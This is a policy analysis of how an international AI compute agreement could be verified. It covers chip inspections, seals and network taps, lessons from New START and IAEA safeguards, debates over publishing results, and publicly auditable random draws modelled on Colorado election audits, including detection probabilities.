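Inspectors can count the chips and compare their serial numbers with the declaration. They can't rely on labels, since American prosecutors allege that smugglers used non-working replica servers to prepare for a government inspection. Inspectors would need to open servers, switch them on, and have each chip sign a newly generated random number, which a replica cannot do. A genuine chip in another building could supply the signature over the network, so the inspectors should disconnect the server first.

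Testing every chip this way would take too long. The 100 MW site in the earlier example could hold 69,000 H100s, or about 8,600 servers with eight chips each. Five pairs of inspectors who spent ten minutes on each server would need 288 hours, or 12 days without a break. In practice they would count all the servers and test a random sample.

Inspectors can also compare the building with the owner's floor plan and follow the cables to confirm that every cable leaving the building passes through a tap.

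The host will worry that the verifier's taps contain spying equipment. The verifier could bring several identical taps and let the host choose which to install and which to take apart. If the verifier had tampered with one, the host might choose that one to take apart.

An inspector's visit shows the state of a building for only a few hours, but a numbered seal left on a tap's case lets the next inspector see whether anyone has opened it since. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons, relies heavily on seals. In 2025 it verified more than 24,000 of them and maintained nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). A broken seal does not show what happened, since a technician may have opened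 the case to replace a fan.

Even a perfect inspection could not show what the chips computed last month. Baker (2023) points out in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that nuclear inspectors have an advantage, because uranium and plutonium emit radiation and are unusually easy to track. A chip used to train a forbidden model looks the same as one used to answer customers' questions. Inspectors can make the evidence from taps and sensors more trustworthy, but they cannot replace it.

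### A visit from arrival to report

Long before the first visit, negotiators have to settle who the inspectors may be and how they will travel. New START, which limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons from 2011 to 2026, set detailed rules for this in its *Annex on Inspection Activities to the Protocol to the Treaty*. Within five days of the treaty taking effect, each side had to list the types of aeroplane its inspectors would use, and the other side then had ten days to object.

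Such details can become grounds for refusing inspections. When the United States tried to resume inspections in 2022 after a pandemic pause, Russia refused, arguing that American visa and travel restrictions kept Russian inspectors from making their own visits. The United States denied this.

Who is on the inspection team affects how thoroughly it inspects and who will believe its findings. New START used inspectors from the rival state, who had a strong reason to be thorough. In a data centre, a rival's engineers would also have a reason to steal designs. The IAEA sends international officials, who are more credible to third countries, but an AI inspectorate might struggle to find experts who had never worked for a company it inspects. A mixed team could include engineers from the verifier and a third country, escorted by the host's staff.

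The next choice is how much notice to give. With a week's warning, an owner could borrow chips from another site, install replicas or stop a forbidden training run. Inspectors who arrived unannounced might spend hours arguing with guards at the gate. As a compromise, the team could announce its arrival in the country a day ahead but name the site only after landing. From then on, the owner could not move servers in or out.

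The agreement also has to specify which rooms inspectors may enter. If they may enter only the declared server halls, the owner could put undeclared chips in a neighboring room. The agreement could let inspectors look into any room large enough for a server rack but examine equipment only in the server halls.

New START offers a model for protecting secrets during the inspection itself. On some visits, inspectors chose one missile and counted its warheads. The host could cover the cones that held them, provided the inspectors could still see how many warheads there were (Arms Control Association, *New START at a Glance*). In a data centre, the host could cover screens and the parts of the network equipment that reveal its design, but inspectors would still need to see whether a server contained eight chips or none.

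Before leaving, the inspectors and their hosts would write down what they had counted and where they disagreed, and both would sign the record.

### What New START and the IAEA disclosed

New START allowed each side up to 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. IAEA safeguards, the agency's system of declarations and inspections, cover far more countries, and their results reach much more of the public.

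| | New START | IAEA safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| What states declared | Number, type and location of missiles, launchers and bombers, and the warheads on each missile | Amount and location of all nuclear material, for states without nuclear weapons |
| What inspectors checked | Samples of the declared weapons, on up to 18 visits a year by each side | Nuclear material, building layouts, seals and cameras |
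| What the public learned | National totals, plus anything a state chose to reveal about its own forces | Yearly totals and general conclusions about groups of countries |
| What stayed confidential | Site coordinates, serial numbers and site diagrams, unless both sides agreed to release them | States' detailed declarations and, at first, reports on individual countries |
| Status in December 2026 | Expired | In force, but inspectors have no access to Iran's bombed sites |

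New START allowed each side 18 inspections a year, ten at bases with deployed weapons and eight at other places such as storage sites. By February 2023 the two sides had carried out 328 inspections and exchanged 25,449 notifications, according to *The United States Accuses Russia of Not Complying with New START Treaty* (2023). All the inspections took place before the pause in March 2020. Together the two sides were allowed 324 inspections in nine years, so they used practically their whole allowance.

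The notifications also helped coordinate satellite monitoring with inspections. Russia had to give 48 hours' notice before a new solid-fuelled missile left its factory at Votkinsk. A compute agreement could require the same notice for chip shipments, although satellite images could not distinguish a crate of H100s from other freight.

The two governments therefore knew a great deal about each other. Rose Gottemoeller, who led the American negotiators, describes the forces as "laid bare to the other side" in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits*. The public saw much less. When the first national totals came out, the Federation of American Scientists complained in *New START Aggregate Numbers Released* that they contained too little, and urged both sides to publish more.

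In its last declaration, from September 2022, Russia reported 1,549 deployed warheads, one below the treaty limit. The public could see that this figure complied with the treaty but could not check whether it was true. The US State Department later judged that Russia may have exceeded the limit "by a small number" during parts of 2024, and the public could not check that either. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, the judgment relied on satellites and other intelligence methods because inspections had stopped.

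The treaty expired on 5 February 2026 without a successor. In late September, a Kremlin spokesman said that talks on a replacement should have begun "yesterday", as DeCamp (2026) reports in *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*. *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization* (Blinova, 2026), an article from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reports that the American, Russian and Chinese leaders agreed in Shenzhen in November on the need to reduce nuclear risks, but that agreement did not bring the inspectors back.

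The IAEA works on a larger scale, and reported making more than 3,000 checks at over 1,300 facilities and other locations in 190 states in 2024. Its public conclusions specify whether they cover all of a state's nuclear material or only what the state declared. For 75 states, it concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use. For another 61, it could conclude this only of declared material because it was still evaluating whether there was any undeclared material, according to the agency's summary in Energy Jobline's *IAEA Applied Safeguards for 190 States*. An AI inspectorate could publish the same two kinds of conclusion, so that citizens would know whether it had checked only the declared data centres or also searched for others.

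Baker found no known major failures in the strongest version of each nuclear system, although these systems had faced only a few known attempts at serious cheating. An earlier IAEA system concentrated on declared facilities and repeatedly missed undeclared ones. Iraq came close to building nuclear weapons despite inspections, and governments responded by greatly strengthening the system. An AI inspectorate that visited only listed data centres could miss unlisted ones in the same way.

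Inspectors also need the host's permission, as Iran has shown since Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025. By that November, Iran had let inspectors back into almost all the undamaged facilities, with advance notice (IAEA, 2025). But it has never readmitted them to the bombed ones. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the only inspections in the last quarter before the agency's November 2026 board meeting were at the Bushehr power plant.

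In 2025 Iran also declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, which the IAEA has never inspected, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The Associated Press's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) adds that the agency does not know the plant's exact location or whether it contains nuclear material. Without an inspection, a declaration like this is worth very little.

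The Federation of American Scientists considers it implausible that American, Russian or Chinese inspectors will visit one another's territory in the near future. It suggests that states could cooperate to make their missile launchers and bombers easier to count by satellite. This approach would work less well for AI chips, which are kept indoors.

### Handling an ambiguous finding

Many discrepancies will have innocent explanations. An agreement needs a way to resolve these without letting a cheat delay forever.

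An AI agreement could start by requiring owners to explain unusual activity in advance. Article VIII of New START (U.S. Department of State, *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation*, 2010) required each side to take measures, such as notifying the other in advance, if its own actions might cause confusion. A company about to replace 5,000 chips could likewise announce this before inspectors found them missing.

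Inspectors need the right to look more closely if a doubt arises during a visit. The 1991 START treaty let them open certain containers, look inside and measure the contents. If they still could not confirm what was there, they could carry out further procedures, according to the U.S. Department of State's *START Treaty Annex 1 to the Inspection Protocol*. In a data centre, a server that failed its test could next be examined in the sealed room that both sides guard.

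Doubts that remain after the visit would go to a joint commission. New START's commission had met 19 times by February 2023, and Gottemoeller calls it "an all-important mechanism".

A state that refuses to cooperate may leave the original question unanswered. Baker and colleagues suggest that other states could then presume a violation, and that an agreement could make the refusal itself a breach. The United States took the second approach in January 2023, when it accused Russia of refusing inspections and failing to convene the commission on time. It could establish both without knowing how many warheads Russia had. The public could follow this dispute fairly well, because both governments accepted that the visits had not happened and disagreed only about whether the treaty excused Russia.

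Another Iranian case remained unresolved for years. IAEA inspectors found man-made uranium particles at three undeclared locations they visited in 2019 and 2020. In June 2025, the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, publicly named all three. He said Iran had repeatedly failed to answer the agency's questions or given answers that were not technically credible, and had tried to clean up the locations. The agency's board found Iran in non-compliance that month. Citizens could not test the particles, but they could learn where inspectors had found them and how Iran had responded.

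Five years would be far too long for a compute agreement. The IAEA aims to detect within a month the diversion of enough highly enriched uranium for about one bomb (IAEA 2025). At 40 percent utilisation, the 100 MW site could perform 10^26 FLOP in about three weeks with 8-bit numbers, or six weeks with 16-bit ones. An owner who delayed an answer for several months would have time to finish a forbidden training run and move the model elsewhere.

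### The dispute over publication

Supporters of publication worry that governments will overlook each other's breaches. Two states might both want to exceed a compute cap, or one might ignore a violation to save a trade deal. If the inspectors' findings were public, other countries could object. Opponents reply that governments sometimes need privacy to correct a mistake without humiliation. Delaying publication would meet much of this concern. The parties could have 90 days to resolve a discrepancy before publishing it. They would have to publish the explanation too, because otherwise they could mark every breach "resolved".

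Publication would also help countries that have no spy satellites or large intelligence agencies. Confidential briefings would arguably help them just as much, since the IAEA sends its reports on Iran to its member states. But those reports often become public anyway. Reuters and the Associated Press both saw the confidential report of 13 November 2026 on the day the agency circulated it. If an AI inspectorate reported to many governments, the alternative to planned publication might be leaks that show only part of the evidence.

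Another argument for publication is that secret intelligence persuades only the people who can see it. Secrecy is usually meant to protect sources, but that reason is much weaker for inspections, because the host's escorts watch the inspectors collect the evidence.

The objection about attacks is more serious, because a government that fears an air strike is unlikely to want to publish a diagram of a data centre's power supply. In November 2026, Iran told the IAEA that talks on monitoring could not proceed while the country was under military threat. It also stressed the need for confidentiality after the United States offered up to $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear programme, according to the Associated Press.

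The case against publication is convincing for floor plans, cable routes and guard schedules, but much less so for the existence of a large site. Epoch AI's public database already covers 96 data centres. Baker notes that nearly all states have disclosed the locations of their nuclear energy facilities for verification, and that the United States and the Soviet Union shared the locations of their nuclear weapon bases, though sharing a location with a rival or an inspectorate is not the same as publishing it.

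Companies would object that competitors could learn from the inspectors' data. The number of chips at a site reveals how much computing power its owner can sell, and utilisation reveals how good its engineers are. National totals would usually hide most of this. But if a country's published total rose from 1,030,000 to 1,130,000 H100-equivalents in a quarter when it opened only one data centre, anyone could guess that the new site has about 100,000. The parties could round the totals or publish them once a year, but either change would make them less useful to an auditor.

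Another objection is that open countries already reveal more than closed ones, as the public records on American and Chinese data centres show. A duty to publish inspection results could narrow this gap by making both countries release the same information, but only while both complied. In May 2023 the United States voluntarily published its New START totals even though Russia had not provided its own update in March.

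Finally, amateurs may misread published data and make false accusations. If inspectors test 2,000 servers a year and 1 percent fail for innocent reasons, a hostile newspaper could report the 20 discrepancies as 20 violations. But people already make accusations from worse evidence, and an official explanation gives an honest owner evidence to cite in response. This supports publishing each discrepancy together with what inspectors concluded about it, but not long lists of serial numbers that few readers could interpret.

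Much of the disagreement depends on whom the agreement has to convince. New START shows that two states can verify a great deal while publishing little more than totals. If the agreement only has to convince the rival government, publishing more would create risks without telling the rival anything new. If it must also convince citizens and third countries, confidential inspections leave them in the same position as German voters in 2005, who had to trust test reports they could not read.

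Rival governments probably have to take priority over the public, because without their consent there would be no inspections to report on. That is a good reason to keep floor plans secret, but not to withhold the number of visits.

### A record that would cost little to publish

The parties could publish a short record every quarter. With invented figures, it might look like this:

| Entry | Figure |
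|---|---|
| Declared data centres | 40 |
| Declared chips | 1,030,000 H100-equivalents |
| Inspections requested | 6, with dates |
| Inspections completed | 5, with dates |
| Servers tested | 1,200 |
| Discrepancies found | 12 |
| Explained | 10: eight faulty chips and two clerical errors |
| Corrected in the declaration | 1 |
| Still open after 90 days | 1: a broken seal on a network tap |

None of these entries would reveal a site's layout or a company's code. A layperson could see that one inspection did not take place and ask why. They could also compare the chip total with public sales estimates, and check in the next record whether inspectors found out who broke the seal.

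Each side should publish its own copy of the record. If the declaring party listed ten explained discrepancies and the verifier accepted only seven, readers would know that the two sides disagreed about three. Matching copies could still be false if the governments were colluding, which is a reason for a third country's inspectors to publish one as well.

The parties could also publish a commitment to the full confidential report on the day the inspectors sign it, without revealing its contents. Confidential reports sometimes become public later. For example, the IAEA (2025) lifted the restriction on a report about Iran at a board meeting that March. If the parties released the commitment's mask with the report, anyone with a hashing program could confirm that the text had not changed since the inspectors signed it.

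## Choosing what to inspect by a public draw

Inspectors cannot test every server or read every log, so someone has to choose what they see. An owner would choose compliant sites. A rival state might choose the sites with the most valuable secrets. If the two governments chose together, the public could not tell whether they had agreed to avoid an inconvenient site. A random draw that anyone can audit deals with all three problems.

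The court procedure needs few changes for this task. The published messages can determine which data centre inspectors visit, just as they determine which judge gets a case. American election officials already draw audit samples in public.

### How Colorado draws ballots for an audit

A risk-limiting audit tests an election result by comparing randomly chosen paper ballots with the voting machines' records. The risk limit is the largest chance that the audit will fail to catch and correct a wrong result. Sixteen American states use such audits, according to *Texas launches audit of Senate race results after Democratic sweep* (Radcliffe, 2026). Colorado has held them since 2017.

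The Colorado Secretary of State's *Rule 25. Post-election audit* (2024) sets out the steps for choosing which ballots to audit. By the tenth day after the election, each county prepares a manifest listing its ballots and the containers that hold them, and a file with the machines' record of each ballot. The county hashes both files and uploads them to the state. On the thirteenth day, state officials hold a public meeting to create a random number of at least 20 digits, called the seed. Randomly chosen members of the public take turns rolling a ten-sided die for each digit. A program turns the seed into a list of ballots, which the state publishes by midnight.

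By then a county can no longer change its records to suit the draw, because an altered file would not match the hash. Auditors from different parties find each chosen ballot, check the seal on its container against the custody log, and record the votes they see. The state compares their readings with the machines' records and publishes the results. If the sample leaves too much doubt, the state draws more ballots, and the audit can end in a full hand count.

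After the election of 4 November 2025, Colorado counties counted ballots until 14 November and finished the audit on 19 November, according to the Colorado Secretary of State's *Statewide Bipartisan Post-Election Audit Complete* (2025). The draw took place on 17 November, after counting had ended. The office's *Colorado Begins Post-Election Audit of 2025 Coordinated Election* (2025) lists all twenty rolls, which make the seed 54023377576816319259. Anyone can enter this seed and the counties' manifests into the state's open-source program and check whether it selects the same ballots. The office also posted the hashes, a video of the meeting, data from both audit rounds and a report on discrepancies. The audit's risk limit was 3 percent.

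A case from Ohio shows why the timing and the public draw matter. Prosecutors accused two Cuyahoga County election workers of rigging a recount of the 2004 presidential vote by spending three days behind closed doors picking ballots that would match the machine count (Los Angeles Times, *Ohio poll workers convicted*). They allegedly did this to avoid a long hand count (Election Law @ Moritz, *State v. Maiden*, 2007). A jury convicted both workers in January 2007, but the court later scheduled another trial. The case ended that November with no-contest pleas and probation, without any admission of wrongdoing (Turner, *Elections board workers take plea deal*, 2007). If a public seed determines which ballots are recounted, spectators can check that nobody selected them in advance, which they cannot tell by looking at the stack.

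### The same steps for a compute declaration

Suppose a declaring party lists 20 data centres, one of which is the 100 MW site with 69,000 H100s from the earlier example. The owner divides that site's logs for a 90-day period into 10,000 segments, each covering a hundredth of the chips for about 22 hours. An audit of the logs could then go as follows:

1. **The declaring party fixes its records.** It publishes a numbered list of sites and a separate commitment to each of the 10,000 log segments.
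2. **The participants commit to shares.** The declaring party, a rival state, a third country and a scientific academy each choose a random 20-digit number and publish a signed commitment to it.
3. **The participants reveal their shares.** Anyone can check them against the commitments.
4. **A published rule selects the sample.** A program adds the four numbers and keeps the last 20 digits as the seed. It then hashes the seed together with 1, then with 2, and so on. The remainder after dividing each hash by 10,000 is the number of a segment. The program skips repeats and stops when it has 300 segments.
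5. **The declaring party opens the chosen segments.** Inspectors see these logs in a guarded room and check that each one matches its commitment. They then test whether the logs are true, for example by repeating some of the work.
6. **The inspectors report on every chosen number.** For each segment they publish whether it passed, failed or was missing.

The owner must fix the logs before it learns the seed. Otherwise, it could record the 300 selected segments honestly and falsify the rest.

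Silva and colleagues mention a variant of their court procedure in which one result seeds many draws. The list of commitments would also be easy to publish, since 10,000 hashes of 64 characters each take up 640 kilobytes, less than many photographs. As in the court draw, each commitment needs its own mask, so that nobody can guess the entry behind it.

The two lists need different levels of secrecy. Baker and colleagues consider declarations of how a company used its chips highly sensitive, because they would contain its models and algorithms. Declarations of who owns which data centres are less useful to a rival. The parties could therefore publish the names of most sites but publish only commitments to the logs.

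Colorado also requires counties to keep the manifest independently of the voting system and to check that its ballot count matches the system's. Without a similar check, an owner could leave a busy day out of the logs. Network taps could supply the independent record.

### What a sample of 300 can find

Suppose that 1 percent of the 10,000 segments are false. Each pick then has a 99 percent chance of missing them, and the chance that the sample contains at least one is:

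1 − 0.99^300 = about 95 percent

The size of the whole list hardly affects the chance of finding a false segment. If 1 percent of ten million segments were false, a random sample of 300 would include at least one of them about 95 percent of the time. This calculation treats the picks as independent, and skipping repeats makes the true figure slightly higher.

Whether 1 percent is a serious violation depends on the compute cap. At 40 percent utilisation, the site could perform 4.2 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days, or 4.2 × 10^22 per segment. To hide a training run of 10^25 FLOP, the owner would have to falsify about 238 segments, and the sample would almost certainly include at least one of them. A run of 10^24 FLOP, the limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, would fit into 24 segments, and the sample would miss all of them about half the time.

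These figures assume that inspectors always recognise a false log when they see one. If they sometimes fail, the chance of exposing the 1 percent falls:

| Chance of recognising a false log | Chance that a sample of 300 exposes at least one |
|---|---|
| 100 percent | 95 percent |
| 75 percent | 90 percent |
| 50 percent | 78 percent |
| 10 percent | 26 percent |

If inspectors recognise only half of the false logs they read, doubling the sample to 600 brings the chance of finding one back to 95 percent. But this only works if their mistakes are independent. If the owner has found a way of forging logs that always fools the inspectors, the inspectors could read all 10,000 and find nothing. This is a concern for training runs, because the methods for repeating recorded work are less developed for training than for answering customers' requests.

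A true log can also fail the test because of a technical fault. If this happens to one true log in a thousand, an honest owner has a 26 percent chance of at least one failure in a sample of 300. In *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, Cankaya warns that an agreement would quickly collapse if the verifier treated every fault as a violation. But excusing every failure as a fault would make cheating less risky.

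Acting only on two or more failures would reduce false alarms to about 4 percent, but it would also reduce the chance of catching the cheat from 95 to about 80 percent. Drawing another sample after a single failure, much as Colorado does when its first sample is inconclusive, seems better than ignoring the failure or making an accusation.

Inspectors could use the same kind of draw to choose individual chips. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), by Yonadav Shavit, proposes chips that store hashes of the models they train. It calculates that if an owner had 100,000 chips as fast as the H100, inspectors would need to examine 771 of them a year to have a 90 percent chance of catching a training run of about 10^25 FLOP. If the owner had ten million, inspectors would need to examine about 77,000 a year, because the same run would occupy a much smaller share of the owner's chips.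 At each inspection they would compare the chip's serial number with the one drawn, so that the owner could not substitute a different chip.

Sampling works less well for whole sites, because there are so few of them. With one bad site among 20, a single visit has a 5 percent chance of finding it. To reach 95 percent in one round, inspectors would have to visit 19 of the 20. With one visit every three months for four years, the chance is:

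1 − 0.95^16 = 56 percent

For this calculation, each site must go back on the list after a visit. Otherwise the owner could move forbidden work to a site that inspectors had already visited. The parties could also give large sites a higher chance of being drawn by entering them on the list several times, as the court procedure does for some judges. Every small site would still need a reasonable chance of a visit, or small sites would become the obvious place to cheat.

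### What a refusal does to the odds

Like the defence lawyer in the court example, a cheating owner who reveals last could refuse and force a new draw. The owner then gets caught only if both draws go against it. For the log segments, the chance falls from 95 to about 90 percent:

0.95 × 0.95 = about 90 percent

For the single visit to one of 20 sites, it falls from 5 to 0.25 percent:

0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25 percent

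Cankaya's draft uses the standard condition that cheating is deterred when the chance of getting caught, multiplied by the resulting loss, exceeds the expected gain. If the chance is 5 percent, the loss must be more than 20 times the gain, and if it is 0.25 percent, more than 400 times. So a loophole that barely matters for a large sample of logs could stop a programme of site visits from deterring cheating.

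An owner with one bad site would rarely need to refuse an inspection. With one draw every three months, that site would come up on average once in five years, and the owner could blame a single refusal on a broken connection.

Enlarging the second draw is a good remedy for logs but a poor one for sites. If a refusal led to a new sample of 600 segments, the chance of catching the owner would return to about 95 percent. If it led to ten site visits instead of one, the chance would still be only half the original 5 percent:

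0.05 × 10/20 = 2.5 percent

The new draw would have to include all 20 sites to make refusal pointless. An agreement could make such a draw the automatic penalty, or treat the refusal as a breach, as it would a refused inspection.

A simpler precaution is to make the declaring party reveal its share first. It cannot know which site will be drawn while the other shares are hidden, so it gains nothing by refusing to reveal. This fails only if the last participant to reveal is an accomplice.

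The rival state could reveal last, but it might then refuse to reveal if the draw would not pick a site it wants to spy on. One new draw would raise its chance of getting a particular site among 20 from 5 to 9.75 percent. The agreement could discourage this by counting the blocked draw as one of the rival's permitted visits.

### Who should contribute

The declaring party needs to take part in the draw so that it can be sure its rivals did not steer inspectors towards its most secret building. The rival state needs to take part so that it can be sure the declaring party did not steer them away from a building it wants to hide. A citizen who trusts neither government needs a third participant, such as a country without a large AI industry or a group of universities.

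Ordinary people could take part too. In May 2026, twenty participants in Georgia each rolled one digit of the seed for a statewide audit, according to Homan's *Georgia officials kicked off an audit of this month's election* (2026). That November, randomly picked state employees rolled the dice for a record 20 audits, according to WSB-TV's *Georgia election 2026* (2026).

Dice make a draw easy to understand, but each roll determines only one digit. If a cheat controlled 19 of the 20 rolls, only ten seeds would be possible. Each seed selects 300 of the 10,000 log segments, so the ten samples could cover at most 3,000, and the cheat could safely falsify the other 7,000. When participants add full-length numbers, all 10^20 seeds stay equally likely as long as one honest participant keeps their share secret. A group of citizens could combine the two methods by rolling dice for a 20-digit share,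 provided they kept it secret until the reveal.

*Why Me?* suggests that election officials could replace dice with a public randomness beacon, which would let people check the draw online. A beacon would also suit an audit of logs, but it would be less suitable for surprise visits because the host would learn the result at the same time as everyone else.

### Keeping a visit secret until the inspectors arrive

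A public draw normally announces its result immediately. This does no harm when the draw selects old log segments, because the owner has already committed to them, but it would give the owner advance warning of a site visit.

The verifier can avoid this by delaying its own reveal. Suppose the 20 sites have numbers from 0 to 19. All four participants publish commitments, and then the declaring party reveals 7, the third country 12 and the academy 4, for a total of 23. The verifier has committed to 15 but keeps this number secret. Its inspectors calculate the result privately:

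(23 + 15) mod 20 = 18

The inspectors travel to site 18 and reveal the number 15 and its mask at the gate. The host's guards hash these values, compare the result with the published commitment and repeat the sum. The verifier could not have chosen the site, because it fixed its share before it saw the others. Until the inspectors arrived, the host knew only the total of 23, which left all 20 sites equally likely.

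After the visit, the parties publish the final share and mask, so any citizen can make the same check as the guards. If a site's location is secret, the public record could give only its number, while the inspectors check the address against a commitment that the declaring party made before the draw.

In practice the host will get some warning. It has to let the inspectors' plane land, and it will probably send escorts who can see which way the inspectors are driving. If only one site is within reach of the airport, the host will know the destination as soon as the plane lands. The method also needs a separate share for each visit, since a single seed for the whole year would reveal all the later destinations at the first gate.

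The verifier knows the destination before anyone else and might cancel if the site doesn't interest it. The agreement should therefore set a deadline for publishing the share even if the visit does not take place, and count a cancelled visit against the verifier's allowance. Someone on the verifier's side could also warn the host, which is a more serious danger. The warning would leave no trace in the published record, and every hash and sum would still be correct.

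### What outsiders can check afterwards

| Question | Can outsiders check it? |
|---|---|
| Did the declaring party fix its list before the draw? | Yes, if they saved a copy of the commitments when it published them |
| Was the draw fair? | Yes, if at least one participant chose a random share and kept it secret |
| Did inspectors report on every chosen item? | Yes, by comparing the report with the numbers drawn |
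| Was the list complete? | No |
| Were the logs true? | No, because only the inspectors see them |
| Were the inspectors honest? | No, although inspectors from rival states can watch one another |

A layperson can compare the segment numbers in the report with those drawn. If the draw selected segment 4,172 and the report leaves it out, anyone can ask why.

Colorado had a dispute about the limits of such checks in 2026. Robinson (2026) reports in *Republicans In Colorado refuse to certify midterm results* that Republicans in six counties refused to certify the November election after the state had completed its audit. The party in Boulder County objected that its representatives could not verify the custody of ballots, the signatures, the system logs or the security of the software. One of them, David Brown, said he was not claiming evidence of wrongdoing. The county clerk called the refusal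 a political stunt, and it did not affect the result.

A fair draw of ballots does not answer those questions, whatever the motive. The Boulder party also complained that the audit covered only races won by wide margins. In Colorado, officials choose which races to audit, and the dice rolls determine only which ballots are checked. A compute agreement could have the same weakness if the parties drew fairly from the logs but left out a military data centre. The rules should therefore specify in advance which sites and records go into the draw.

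Inspectors can partly address the risk that the declared list is incomplete by drawing from a list that the declaring party did not write, such as a utility's large customers. Parshall considers small clusters of chips hidden behind the electricity meters of bigger businesses. He calculates how many businesses inspectors would have to visit for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one cluster in a hidden network. In many scenarios, the number of visits is of the same order as the roughly 30,000 inspections that OSHA, the American workplace safety agency, carries out each year.

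The number of visits needed depends strongly on how many clusters the owner has split the chips into. If 100 clusters were hidden among 200,000 suitable businesses, inspectors would need about 5,900 random visits for a 95 percent chance of finding one. With ten clusters they would need about 52,000, and with a single cluster, 190,000. A public draw could show that inspectors chose these businesses fairly, but citizens would still have to trust the utility's list and what the inspectors reported from inside.
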